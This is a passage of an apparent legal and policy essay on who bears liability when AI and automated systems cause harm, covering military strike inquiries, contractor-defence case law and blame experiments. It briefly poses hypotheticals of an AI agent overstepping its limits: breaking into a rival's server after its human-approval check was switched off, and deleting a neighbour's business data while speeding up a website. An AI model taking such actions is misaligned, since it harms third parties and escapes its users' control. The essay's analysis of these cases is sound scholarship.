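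Those rules protect outsiders who deal with an agent, but they don't settle who should finally pay. A sensible starting point is Reed and colleagues' distinction between the goal, which the user sets, and the means, which the agent chooses. If a customer asks for a rival's unpublished prices and the agent breaks into the rival's server, the customer's request created a risk of wrongdoing. If the customer asked only for public prices, the break-in is mostly the developer's failure. The customer should still bear some responsibility if it gave the agent passwords or permissions that the job didn't need.

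A court would then need evidence of how the developer had tried to keep the agent within its instructions. Mukherjee and Chang propose examining the agent itself and using its safety architecture as a proxy for the care its makers took. For the break-in, the court would ask whether the agent had to get a person's approval before entering a system it had no password for, and whether the developer or the customer had switched that check off.

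## Military inquiries into mistaken strikes

Armed forces that kill the wrong people mostly investigate themselves, whereas a company whose AI agent breaks into a server may have to explain itself to a court. Military inquiries are still worth studying because investigators can question people throughout the chain of command and replay the data their machines recorded.

In the United States, a senior commander usually appoints an officer from outside the unit involved to establish the facts. Unlike the NTSB, this officer may recommend discipline. The commander who ordered the inquiry then decides whether to accept the findings, and more senior officials can overrule that decision. Israel's armed forces have a standing fact-finding body that reports to their chief lawyer, who decides whether to open a criminal investigation. A weakness of both arrangements is that the people judging the mistake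 belong to the organisation that made it.

### What a commander answers for

Commanders are responsible for the crimes they order, and under the doctrine of command responsibility they can also be guilty of crimes they did not order. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, covers a commander who had effective control of the forces involved, knew or should have known that they were committing or about to commit crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to stop or punish those crimes.

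A commander's criminal liability for a subordinate's actions presupposes that the subordinate committed a crime. The war crimes most relevant to a mistaken strike involve deliberately attacking civilians, or attacking while knowing that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive. An officer who bombs a building that every record lists as a barracks has done neither, even if it turns out to be a clinic. The commander is then not criminally liable for the strike, even if the headquarters was run so badly that such a mistake was bound to happen.

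Recklessness is harder to classify. In the *Galić* case (2003), the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that wilfully attacking civilians includes attacking them recklessly. An officer who knows there is a serious chance that the barracks is now a clinic, and fires anyway, has not made an honest mistake. Many lawyers read the Rome Statute as requiring more than recklessness.

The law of war also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. A state can break this rule through carelessness without any individual committing a war crime, but its military can still punish the carelessness. American courts-martial, for example, can convict service members of dereliction of duty, which covers ordinary negligence.

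| Incident | Deaths | Main failures found | Whom investigators faulted | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | 290 | Crew mistook a climbing airliner for a diving fighter | The ship's combat team | None |
| Patriot missiles, Iraq war, 2003 | 3 | Wrong classification, poor identification of friendly aircraft, too much automation | No individual | None announced |
| Uruzgan, Afghanistan, 2010 | Up to 23 | Misleading reports from a drone crew, weak oversight by command posts | The drone crew and command posts | Six officers reprimanded or admonished |
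| Kabul, 2021 | 10 | Confirmation bias and poor communication | No individual | None |
| World Central Kitchen, Gaza, 2024 | 7 | Mistaken identification, breaches of procedure | Officers at several levels | Two officers dismissed, three commanders reprimanded |

### Machines that worked as designed

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas and flew towards it. The ship's Aegis combat system, which used conventional automation to track aircraft and guide missiles, correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but crew members reported that a fighter was descending towards them. The ship fired two missiles about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

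Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official investigation (1988) compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew remembered. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had performed as designed, and that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led the crew to distort the data it gave them. The design itself may still have been flawed. The large screens did not show altitude, so sailors had to compare successive numbers on a small readout to tell whether a plane was climbing. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended improving the displays when he endorsed the report. He also argued that Iran was mainly responsible, because it had let an airliner fly into a battle.

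The regional commander wanted to give the ship's air-defence officer a letter of censure, but the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, overruled him. The public version of the report did not mention that the *Vincennes* had been in Iranian waters when it fired. Crowe conceded this in 1992, after journalists uncovered it.

The Patriot inquiries dealt with design much more directly. In March 2003 a Patriot air-defence battery classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radar missile, and the battery's American crew shot the jet down, killing both airmen. In early April another Patriot killed a US Navy pilot. Britain's board of inquiry (2004) found that the software's definition of an anti-radar missile was much broader than the war in Iraq required. The Tornado's identification signal had probably also failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and the US Army had not trained them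 well to recognise false alarms.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined the Patriot system as a whole. Patriot ran largely automatically, and the Army taught operators to trust it, which made sense against a massed missile attack. In Iraq, however, Patriot faced nine ballistic missile attacks, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If the system had misclassified one flight in 4,000, it would have produced about ten false alarms, more than the number of real attacks.

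The Board recommended giving operators more control, which would mean changing the software, the displays and the training. It was also puzzled that nobody had fixed the identification problem, which exercises had repeatedly revealed. The crews had the last chance to prevent these deaths, but the Army and Patriot's designers had known about the weakness for years and had far more time to deal with it.

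### Mistakes with drone video

In February 2010, American special forces in Uruzgan province were watching three vehicles through the camera of a Predator drone flown by a crew in Nevada. Analysts in Florida, who were watching the same video, reported seeing children, but the crew played this down. The ground commander mistook the civilians in the vehicles for insurgents and approved a helicopter attack on them.

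In his investigation (2010), Major General Timothy McHale blamed the drone crew's "inaccurate and unprofessional" reporting and faulted command posts for failing to analyse the information they had. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded or admonished six officers there. The drone crew was not under his command, so he asked the Air Force to investigate them.

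The Kabul strike followed a similar pattern, but no one was disciplined for it. On 29 August 2021, three days after a bomb killed 13 American service members at the city's airport, a drone crew spent hours following a white Toyota. Military personnel took each stop as a sign of another planned bombing. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker. The strike killed him and nine relatives, seven of them children.

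The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike in November 2021 and found that the people involved had made mistakes but had not broken the law, including the law of war. The video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch, though he thought the child was easy to miss. He recommended assigning somebody in the control room to challenge the team's assumptions. That December, the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, accepted his commanders' advice to punish nobody.

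Blaming the process can be fair to the people in the control room, who had little time and feared an imminent attack. But officers had designed that process, and the Uruzgan strike had already shown how easily a team can read hostile intent into a video. In his review, Said did more to correct the procedure than to ask why the military hadn't corrected it earlier. In 2022 Austin approved a plan to add specialists in preventing civilian harm to the commands that plan strikes.

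Israeli drones hit three cars carrying World Central Kitchen staff in Gaza on 1 April 2024. The aid group had coordinated its route with the military, but the details did not reach the people directing the strike. They thought they had seen a gunman and concluded that Hamas had taken over the cars. Within four days, the military published the findings of an inquiry led by a retired general, Yoav Har-Even. The military dismissed a brigade's chief of staff and its fire-support officer, and reprimanded three commanders, up to the head of Southern Command.

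Mark Binskin, a former head of Australia's armed forces, reviewed the inquiry for the Australian government. He concluded that Israel's military had not knowingly attacked the charity but had failed to follow its own procedures. The dead included citizens of Australia, Britain, Poland, the United States and Canada, so several friendly governments were demanding answers. Their pressure probably explains the speed of Israel's response better than anything special about its system.

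### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), which documents civilian deaths in war, has identified 157 of the dead by name. Of these, 123 were children, none older than 13.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside its perimeter. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites satellite images that show a wall appearing between the school and the base sometime from 2013 to 2016. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that the school also had a lively website.

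The American military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence, and presents possible targets for approval. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on it to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 targets were hit in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds.

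#### What American officials have said

President Trump first blamed Iran. In June he said, "I don't think it was us" (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Yet Reuters had reported on 5 March that the military's initial inquiry found American forces were probably responsible. According to Airwars, the military has acknowledged only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the naval base.

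Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command and directed the campaign, testified in May that the investigation was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base. That description is misleading, because a wall had separated the school from the base for about a decade. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) asked whether AI had played a role. The office of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth passed the question to Central Command, which declined to answer.

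The military gave the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command. According to CNN reporting relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, the general still submitted the findings to Central Command itself in April. By early July, military leaders had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. One source said the review couldn't run alongside the independent inquiry. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a similar review contradicted Trump's account of earlier strikes on Iran and the head of the agency that wrote it lost his job.

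Members of Congress have repeatedly asked for the findings. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that senior officials planned to withhold them until after the midterm elections on 3 November. On 26 November, O'Connor reported that the Pentagon had still not released the findings.

#### What the UN mission concluded

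A United Nations fact-finding mission of independent experts reported in September that there were "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The mission described the school as "clearly identifiable".

The mission thought the military's failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and amounted to recklessness, according to passages quoted in *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an article for the anti-war site Antiwar.com. The mission accepted that outdated intelligence was the most likely explanation, and thought the military meant to hit the building but had not properly checked what it was. By contrast, it found that Israel had intentionally directed attacks against a civilian object when it struck Tehran's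 Evin prison in 2025, according to Arab News' *UN report says Israeli airstrike on Iran prison is a war crime*.

"Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The mission's conclusion also depends on recklessness being enough for this crime. An international trial is unlikely to test either point, because neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court.

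#### What the press has reported about the unpublished review

Most of what is publicly known about the causes comes from anonymous officials who spoke to American news organisations. They agree most clearly that the intelligence was outdated. Military records still listed the school as part of the base. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019, but nobody who could correct the target list saw the note. According to Bloomberg, as cited in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), the analyst had logged the note in a system that wasn't connected to the main database.

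CNN's sources made a more serious allegation, that senior commanders had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence for the sake of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the warnings were built into the Pentagon's own target-development platform. If this is true, the strike is much harder to call an honest mistake, because the commanders would have known some of their information might be wrong.

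Bloomberg's sources also pointed to staffing. According to Bloomberg figures relayed by Erfan, a partisan commentator, the Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90% under Hegseth's orders, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Austin's plan had added specialists of this kind after Kabul. No specialist checked the Minab site before the strike. If comparing one target with recent satellite images takes an hour, ten people could check 1,000 targets in two and a half working weeks, while one person would need about six months.

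The reports about Maven are less damning than some headlines. Bloomberg's sources said Maven recommended the site for attack on the first day, some staff trusted its recommendations too much, and it cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a person had made the final decision. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) puts the blame on AI in its headline, but its summary also lists old intelligence and staff cuts.

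Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites former officials who gave the opposite account. They said a fixed site like the base would have come from a target list that people had compiled over decades and military lawyers had scrutinised, and that human reviewers would have looked at it again a day or two before the strike. That is how the system is supposed to work, but Maven could still have passed on an old mistake, since the error was in the military's records before Maven recommended anything. Human approval is a weak safeguard if the reviewer has only minutes and sees the same outdated record as the software.

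#### The companies behind Maven

Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The first claim is a strong defence, because Central Command controlled the target records and a supplier can't know what every building in Iran is used for.

The second part is less convincing. Some of Central Command's staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it didn't. After the strike, Palantir added a feature to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag mistakes that human reviewers had missed. This suggests that Palantir could have built the feature earlier, though it doesn't prove that the earlier product was defective. American courts generally don't accept later improvements as proof of fault, because that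 would discourage companies from making them. Palantir could also have told users plainly that Maven did not check the age of its data.

The reports conflict on this point, since CNN's sources described a platform that did issue warnings. Those warnings may have come from different software, or may have been general reminders that a file was old rather than alerts about this school. If senior commanders ignored a clear warning, most of the fault lies with them. If staff wrongly believed that Maven had checked the file, more of the fault lies with Palantir and the officers who trained the staff. The unpublished review could probably resolve this, which is a good reason to release it.

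Anthropic's connection to the strike is less direct. The Decoder reports that the company's model, Claude, was embedded in Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. There is no public evidence that Claude caused the error, but Anthropic can't learn much from the disaster unless it can find out whether Claude recommended the school.

### Do the inquiries reach the designers?

Investigators have sometimes criticised a weapon's design, as they did with the *Vincennes* and the Patriot, but did not hold a manufacturer responsible. A general can reprimand a major but has no authority over a contractor's engineers. The military also sets the requirements and accepts the finished product, so investigators who condemn the design are partly condemning the military. The military may well also pay the same company to fix the flaws.

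Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features in AI tools that prevent such harm, "so they don't get them". As with Shavell's pedestrians, the people at risk aren't the customers, and militaries don't reward developers for making safer tools. The Pentagon could change this faster than any court, for example by refusing to buy targeting software that recommends a site without showing when somebody last verified what was there.

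To improve such tools, a military also has to know when it used them. A US military spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether specific strikes had relied on AI, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Without a record of when AI was used, investigators can't tell whether a recommendation was wrong or whether staff checked it less carefully because it came from software, and designers never hear about either problem. Victims' families have occasionally tried to hold designers liable. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air 655, for example, sued companies that had supplied the *Vincennes*'s weapons system.

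## Lawsuits against the makers of weapons

The relatives who sued over Iran Air 655 lost, and no court decided whether the ship's weapons system was badly designed. Lawsuits over people killed by mistake with American weapons usually end this way, because the military is immune from most of them and for decades judges gave its suppliers much of the same protection. In April 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed that protection, which could matter a good deal to companies that sell AI to the armed forces.

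### Why the military is missing from these cases

Nobody can sue the US government without its consent. In the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, Congress consented to many claims for carelessness. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors*, the government is still immune from claims that arise in a foreign country, from its combatant activities in wartime, or from decisions that involve official discretion. At least the foreign-country and combat exceptions would block claims by families from Minab. The Supreme Court has also ruled that the government isn't liable to American soldiers for injuries connected with their service.

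The injured person can therefore sue only the company that made the equipment, not the party that chose the weapon, trained the crew and ordered the strike. The Act doesn't give contractors immunity, but courts have used its exceptions to hold that federal law overrides, or "preempts", some state-law claims against them.

### Boyle and the government contractor defence

The leading case is *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). A Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia during training. The pilot survived the impact but drowned, apparently because water pressure held the escape hatch shut. The hatch opened outward, as the government's contract required. His family argued that a reasonably safe hatch would have opened inward.

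The manufacturer couldn't build a hatch that satisfied both the contract and the family's view of state law. The Supreme Court reasoned that choosing a design for military equipment is the kind of discretionary decision for which Congress had kept the government immune. If juries could make the manufacturer pay for that decision, it would raise its prices, and the government would end up paying after all. The Court therefore created the government contractor defence, which protects a supplier from claims over a defective design if:

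1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about any dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

The duty to warn exists because a supplier with complete immunity might keep quiet about a danger. The supplier could lose the contract by mentioning it and would face no penalty for hiding it.

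*Boyle* divides fault sensibly between a supplier and its customer. If officers knew the risks of an outward-opening hatch and chose it anyway, they were responsible for that choice. But the government, which employs the officers, is immune, so nobody else is liable for the share of fault that *Boyle* removes from the manufacturer.

### Iran Air 655: no duty to the passengers

In *Nejad v. United States* (1989), relatives of four passengers sued the government and 12 contractors that had supplied the *Vincennes* or its equipment, including the Aegis combat system. The relatives said they were challenging only the Navy's carelessness in carrying out the president's orders. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California held that this was still a "political question", which the Constitution leaves to the president and the military. It added that judges have no standards for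 deciding whether a crew took reasonable care in combat.

In 1992, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that reasoning in *Koohi v. United States*. It pointed out that the Supreme Court had reviewed the Navy's wartime seizure of two Spanish fishing boats in 1900. It added that the relatives were asking only for money, so a judge wouldn't have to tell the Navy how to run its ships.

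The court still ruled against the relatives. It held that the Navy's fighting in the Gulf counted as a "time of war" even though Congress had never declared war, so the government was immune however carelessly the crew had acted. The court also rejected their separate claim that Aegis was badly designed, extending the combat exception to the system's makers. It reasoned that Aegis existed partly to protect American sailors, and that neither the military nor its suppliers owe a duty of care to people against whom authorised force is directed, even if, like the passengers, they were targeted by mistake.

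The Ninth Circuit gave three reasons for keeping tort law out of combat. Fear of liability might make troops too cautious, the government shouldn't be punished for wartime mistakes, and it makes little sense to compensate a few victims of negligence when war harms so many innocent people. The first reason is persuasive for a crew with minutes to decide whether a plane is attacking, but much weaker for engineers who had years to decide whether a screen should show that the plane was climbing.

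The families of the Iranian victims eventually got money through a 1996 settlement between the United States and Iran, which had sued at the International Court of Justice. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranians who died, without admitting legal liability. The settlement didn't divide the fault among the crew, the Navy and the designers of Aegis, and the designers paid nothing.

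### A missile that may have been defective

On 29 January 1991, during the Gulf War, a Maverick missile fired by an American A-10 aircraft hit a Marine vehicle near the Kuwaiti border and killed six Marines. Their families sued the manufacturer, Hughes Aircraft. To get around *Boyle*, they alleged a manufacturing defect instead of a design defect, because a missile with a manufacturing defect doesn't match what the government ordered.

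In *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft Co* (1993), from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, Judge Letts dismissed the case before the families could obtain any evidence from Hughes. He gave three alternative grounds:

- **Preemption:** federal law overrode the claims, both because the Maverick was a sophisticated weapon with no civilian equivalent and because the deaths happened in combat.
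- **State secrets:** the government may withhold evidence that would endanger national security, and neither side could argue its case without classified details of the missile and the pilots' orders.
- **Political question:** a court would have to rule out pilot error and bad orders before it could blame the missile, and for that it would have to judge how the military had treated its own soldiers.

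Letts criticised the families for having no evidence that Hughes had caused the deaths, but his ruling also prevented them from looking for it.

He thought liability would make manufacturers too careful when soldiers needed weapons quickly. That could be true in a long war, but he acknowledged in a footnote that, as far as anyone knew, the equipment used in the Gulf had been made in peacetime. He also argued that the government could discipline a bad supplier by ending its contracts or prosecuting it. The threat is real for a company that depends on military orders, but less convincing when the military depends just as heavily on the company or when investigators never establish that the product failed.

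Other judges have given manufacturers less protection. In *McMahon v. General Dynamics Corp.* (2013), a federal court in New Jersey refused to apply *Boyle* to an allegedly defective machine gun, because a manufacturing mistake is not a government decision. That seems the better reading of *Boyle*. The secrecy problem is harder to answer, and it applies at least as strongly to software whose data and methods are classified.

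### Hencely v. Fluor: no blanket immunity

By 2026 some appeals courts had gone further than *Boyle*. In *Saleh v. Titan Corp.* (2009), former prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq sued the companies that had supplied interrogators and interpreters there. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled that state law doesn't apply to contractors who are integrated into combat operations under military command. The Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, adopted a version of this rule that protected contractors even if they had disobeyed the military.

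The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026). Fluor provided logistics at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, where the military required contractors to hire as many Afghans as possible. Ahmad Nayeb worked for one of Fluor's subcontractors. The military knew he had once been involved with the Taliban and approved him anyway. Fluor was supposed to keep him in constant view when he was away from his work site. In November 2016 he walked around the base unsupervised for nearly an hour, wearing a bomb he had made there with tools he didn't need for his job. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier, stopped to question him, and Nayeb detonated the bomb. The explosion killed five people and wounded 17, including Hencely, who is permanently disabled.

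The Army's investigators called Fluor's complacency and poor supervision "the primary contributing factor". Hencely sued under South Carolina law, and the Fourth Circuit held that his claims were preempted.

On 22 April 2026 the Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government told it to do the thing the lawsuit is about. The Army had told Fluor to hire Afghans, but it hadn't told Fluor to leave Nayeb unsupervised or lend him tools. Even in a war zone, federal law displaces a claim only if the conduct can reasonably be considered "the military's own conduct or decision". Thomas added that working for the government doesn't by itself give a company the government's immunity, and that the Defense Department had warned contractors in 2008 that they could be liable for their own negligence.

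The court assumed for the purposes of the appeal that Fluor had broken its instructions, and sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether Fluor was negligent.

#### The dissent and the empty chair

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, argued that state tort law cannot apply to war because the Constitution gives the federal government exclusive power over it. He expected Fluor to blame the military for admitting a former Taliban member. Lawyers might then question commanders about their strategy and demand secret documents, and a jury would judge a wartime policy.

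Alito also raised a problem with how the damages would be shared. He thought Fluor and the military might both be at fault. If they were, the military's immunity would have the same effect as a co-defendant's bankruptcy. Under South Carolina's rule of joint and several liability, Fluor could owe all the compensatory damages, including the military's share.

Alito is right that a trial would be awkward for the military, and that Fluor might pay for someone else's mistakes. But the Fourth Circuit's rule kept Hencely from recovering anything from Fluor even if Fluor had ignored its orders. A contractor that breaks the military's safety rules also has a weak claim to protection based on military authority.

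Congress could still override the decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026) notes that a statute already shields contractors that test atomic weapons. Unless Congress acts, contractors seeking protection will have to show a close link between what they did and a specific federal policy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling*.

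### How the test might apply to targeting software

No court has decided how *Boyle* and *Hencely* apply to a supplier of targeting software, so the results in this table are predictions. Suppose the software recommends a building as a military target from an old record, an officer approves the strike, and the building turns out to be a school. The victims' families say the software should have flagged the record as out of date.

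| What the contract said | Example | Is the claim likely to be preempted? |
|---|---|---|
| Precise specifications, which the supplier followed | The military approved a screen that leaves out the date of the last check | Yes, if the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew about |
| Precise specifications, which the supplier broke | The contract required a warning on records over a year old, but a bug disabled it | Probably not |
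| A goal, with the design left to the supplier | The contract asked for fast, ranked recommendations and did not mention old records | Probably not |

A supplier that built the screen exactly as ordered is in the same position as the helicopter manufacturer. But if its tests showed that officers assumed the software had checked every record, and the military didn't know this, the supplier would have to report the results or it could lose its protection.

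The supplier with the disabled warning looks more like Fluor, because it failed to do what the military asked. The supplier would probably argue that the officer's approval made the strike a military decision. It did, but the families would be suing over the missing warning, and the military never decided to do without one.

The closest comparison for a supplier that chooses its own design is the Supreme Court's air conditioner example in *Boyle*. If the government specifies only the cooling capacity, the manufacturer can meet the contract and still add a safety feature that state law requires. The Court also said that the defence generally wouldn't cover a stock product. An AI developer that sells the military the same general-purpose model it sells to everyone else would therefore struggle to use the defence, at least for flaws in the standard model.

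In a real contract, the military might specify the map in great detail and leave the ranking method to the supplier. The Congressional Research Service describes a case about work connected with the New Orleans levees, in which the Fifth Circuit held that precise instructions for one part of a project don't protect the contractor from liability for the rest. The Eleventh Circuit, in a case about helicopter maintenance, appeared to consider the instructions as a whole. The Fifth Circuit's approach fits *Hencely* better, because it depends on what the government decided about the feature that caused the harm.

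Even if their claims weren't preempted, the families would have to prove that the missing warning caused the deaths, probably with classified evidence that the government could withhold. The supplier would also cite *Koohi* to argue that it owed nothing to people the military had targeted, even by mistake. *Hencely* weakens that argument, since leaving out a warning may not be the military's decision, but the Supreme Court didn't rule on that argument. The families of American soldiers killed by the same software would have a somewhat easier case.

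### What liability would change

*Hencely* gives contractors a stronger reason to follow the safety terms in their contracts and to ask for more detailed specifications, since those bring protection. More detail could be useful if it makes officers decide how a system should treat old intelligence, but much less so if a supplier buries the risks in a long document and has an official sign it.

*Boyle*'s duty to warn covers only dangers the developer knows about, so it can favour a developer that never looks for them. The aiding-and-abetting claim against Google can have the same effect. The military could fix this by requiring developers to test how officers use the software. A developer that skipped the tests would then be breaking the military's instructions.

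The main economic argument against such lawsuits is that suppliers would add the expected damages to their prices. In *Bentzlin*, Letts observed that the military is the only customer for a missile, so the government would pay for either the damages or the extra checks needed to avoid them. He also worried that some manufacturers might stop supplying the equipment. AI developers could stop supplying the military more easily than missile manufacturers could, because most of them have plenty of civilian customers.

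But passing on the cost doesn't remove the incentive if suppliers have to compete. Suppose two companies can each build a targeting system for $100 million, and lawsuits over outdated records would cost an average of $30 million. A warning feature costs $5 million and cuts the average lawsuit cost to $10 million. With liability, the company that includes the warning can bid $115 million, while its rival has to bid $130 million. Without liability, the bids are $105 million and $100 million, so the less safe system is cheaper.

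The argument is much stronger when the military has only one possible supplier, or has agreed to reimburse its costs or indemnify it. The supplier then loses little by being careless. Liability would still put some of the cost of the harm in the government's budget, which could lead officials to demand a safer product. Whether the government should bear that cost for designs it chose is a political question in the ordinary sense, and in *Boyle* the Supreme Court understood Congress to have decided that it should not.

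## Experiments on how people assign blame

If *Hencely* lets more claims against military contractors reach trial, jurors will have to divide the fault between a machine's maker and the people who relied on it. Jurors already do this in civilian cases, but it is hard to tell from their verdicts how they reason, because juries give no reasons and no two cases are alike. To study this, psychologists invent an accident, change one detail, such as whether a person or a machine made the mistake, and ask people who deserves the blame.

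### When a driver and a car both make a mistake

The best-known early result comes from Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*. In September 2017 they asked 786 Americans on Mechanical Turk, an online work platform, to read about a car with a main driver and a backup driver who was supposed to step in after a mistake. Either driver could be a person or a machine. In one story, the main driver did nothing wrong, but the backup swerved into a pedestrian. In the other, the main driver headed for a pedestrian and the backup failed to act. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal role on a 100-point scale.

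When only the backup erred, participants rated it between 81 and 87, and the rating hardly depended on whether the backup was a person or a machine. The results were different when both drivers erred.

| Main driver | Backup driver | Main driver's rating | Backup driver's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 74 | 74 |
| Person | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Person | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

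The case in the third row resembles Tesla's Autopilot and the Uber car in Tempe. A machine's rating was 11 to 15 points lower when its partner was a person than when its partner was another machine, even though it made the same mistake. A person's rating barely depended on whether the partner was a person or a machine. Participants seem to have excused the machine without blaming the person much more, which is milder than a moral crumple zone. They rated people and machines as equally competent, so low expectations of machines don't explain the difference.

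The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The journal version, Awad and Levine (2020), covers five studies. When both drivers erred, the human received about 17 points more blame than the machine in the first two studies and 11 more in the fourth. The gap was only 4 points in the third, where the drivers had to choose between killing one pedestrian and killing five. It was under 3 points in the fifth, the largest study, with 2,000 participants.

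Awad and colleagues warned that juries would let carmakers off too lightly in such cases, and suggested that federal safety rules might have to compensate. They compared this to the years before the 1960s, when people blamed crashes on bad driving and carmakers had little reason to make cars that protected their occupants. The Miami verdict only weakly supports the warning. The jury assigned Tesla 33% of the fault, compared with 44% for the machine when the third row of the table is converted into shares of fault. But the jury had also heard that the driver was reaching for his phone.

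### Why other experiments seem to disagree

Later studies differ on whether people blame the machine or the person more, largely because they compared different things. The result closest to a crumple zone comes from *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), in which participants held a person more responsible for a bad moral outcome when the person's teammate was an AI than when it was another human. The person's own rating rose in this study, which hardly happened with the two drivers.

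*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) seems to suggest the opposite. In its first experiment, 50 people read a story about an AI system and its user, and gave the AI 78 points for blame and the user 45. They also thought the AI was better able to foresee the outcome. But no version of the story replaced the AI with a human assistant, so the gap may come from the events in the story rather than a general harshness towards AI.

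*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews several other experiments. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found more blame for automated drivers than for human ones in every situation they tested. Shank and DeSanti (2018) used stories based on real AI failures. When a story described a moral violation, participants saw more wrongdoing by the AI, but not by the company, programmers or users behind it. This is bad for deterrence, because blaming only the machine penalizes no one. However, when Lima and colleagues (2023) asked who should pay for harm caused by machines, people expected developers to pay more than users. Ratings of moral blame may therefore understate what jurors would make a developer pay.

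Blame judgments also depend on who is asked. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, surveyed 34 staff at one Japanese fire station about a crash in a self-driving ambulance whose crew would not have to touch the wheel or pedals. For a crash on a non-emergency trip, 21 still held the crew primarily responsible, while eight chose the driving system or its manufacturer and five chose the fire department. The sample is tiny, but the respondents were judging a job they might do themselves. Operators who feel that strongly about their duty may accept blame that a manufacturer should share.

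### Jurors who blame the AI itself

Most of these studies asked for separate ratings, so participants could blame everybody heavily. Jurors have to divide 100% of the fault, and only among parties that the law recognises. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 199 Americans from Prolific, another online platform. The participants learned a simplified legal test, under which a party is at fault if it acted without reasonable care, if the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, and if harm of that kind was foreseeable. Each then judged two of four invented cases:

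- A fan made fake recordings of an influencer pleading for help, one of them with AI, and a scammer used a recording to extract money from her husband.
- A man with a kidney condition ignored an AI diet plan's warning to see a doctor, and followed a friend's advice to fast as well.
- An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduced long passages for strangers.
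- A restaurant owner asked an AI system to speed up his website, and it deleted a neighbour's business data from a server they shared.

Each victim lost $100,000 and sued both the user and the company that had developed and deployed the AI system. In the first of three phases, participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company and the AI system. They then learned that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and divided the fault again among the other three. Finally, they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money and could revise their percentages.

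Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks on both cases, 69 (36.3%) gave the AI some fault at least once. Participants assigned it some fault in nearly 40% of answers about the novel and the deleted data, where the company had helped cause the harm, but in 16% of answers about the fake kidnapping and 10% about the diet.

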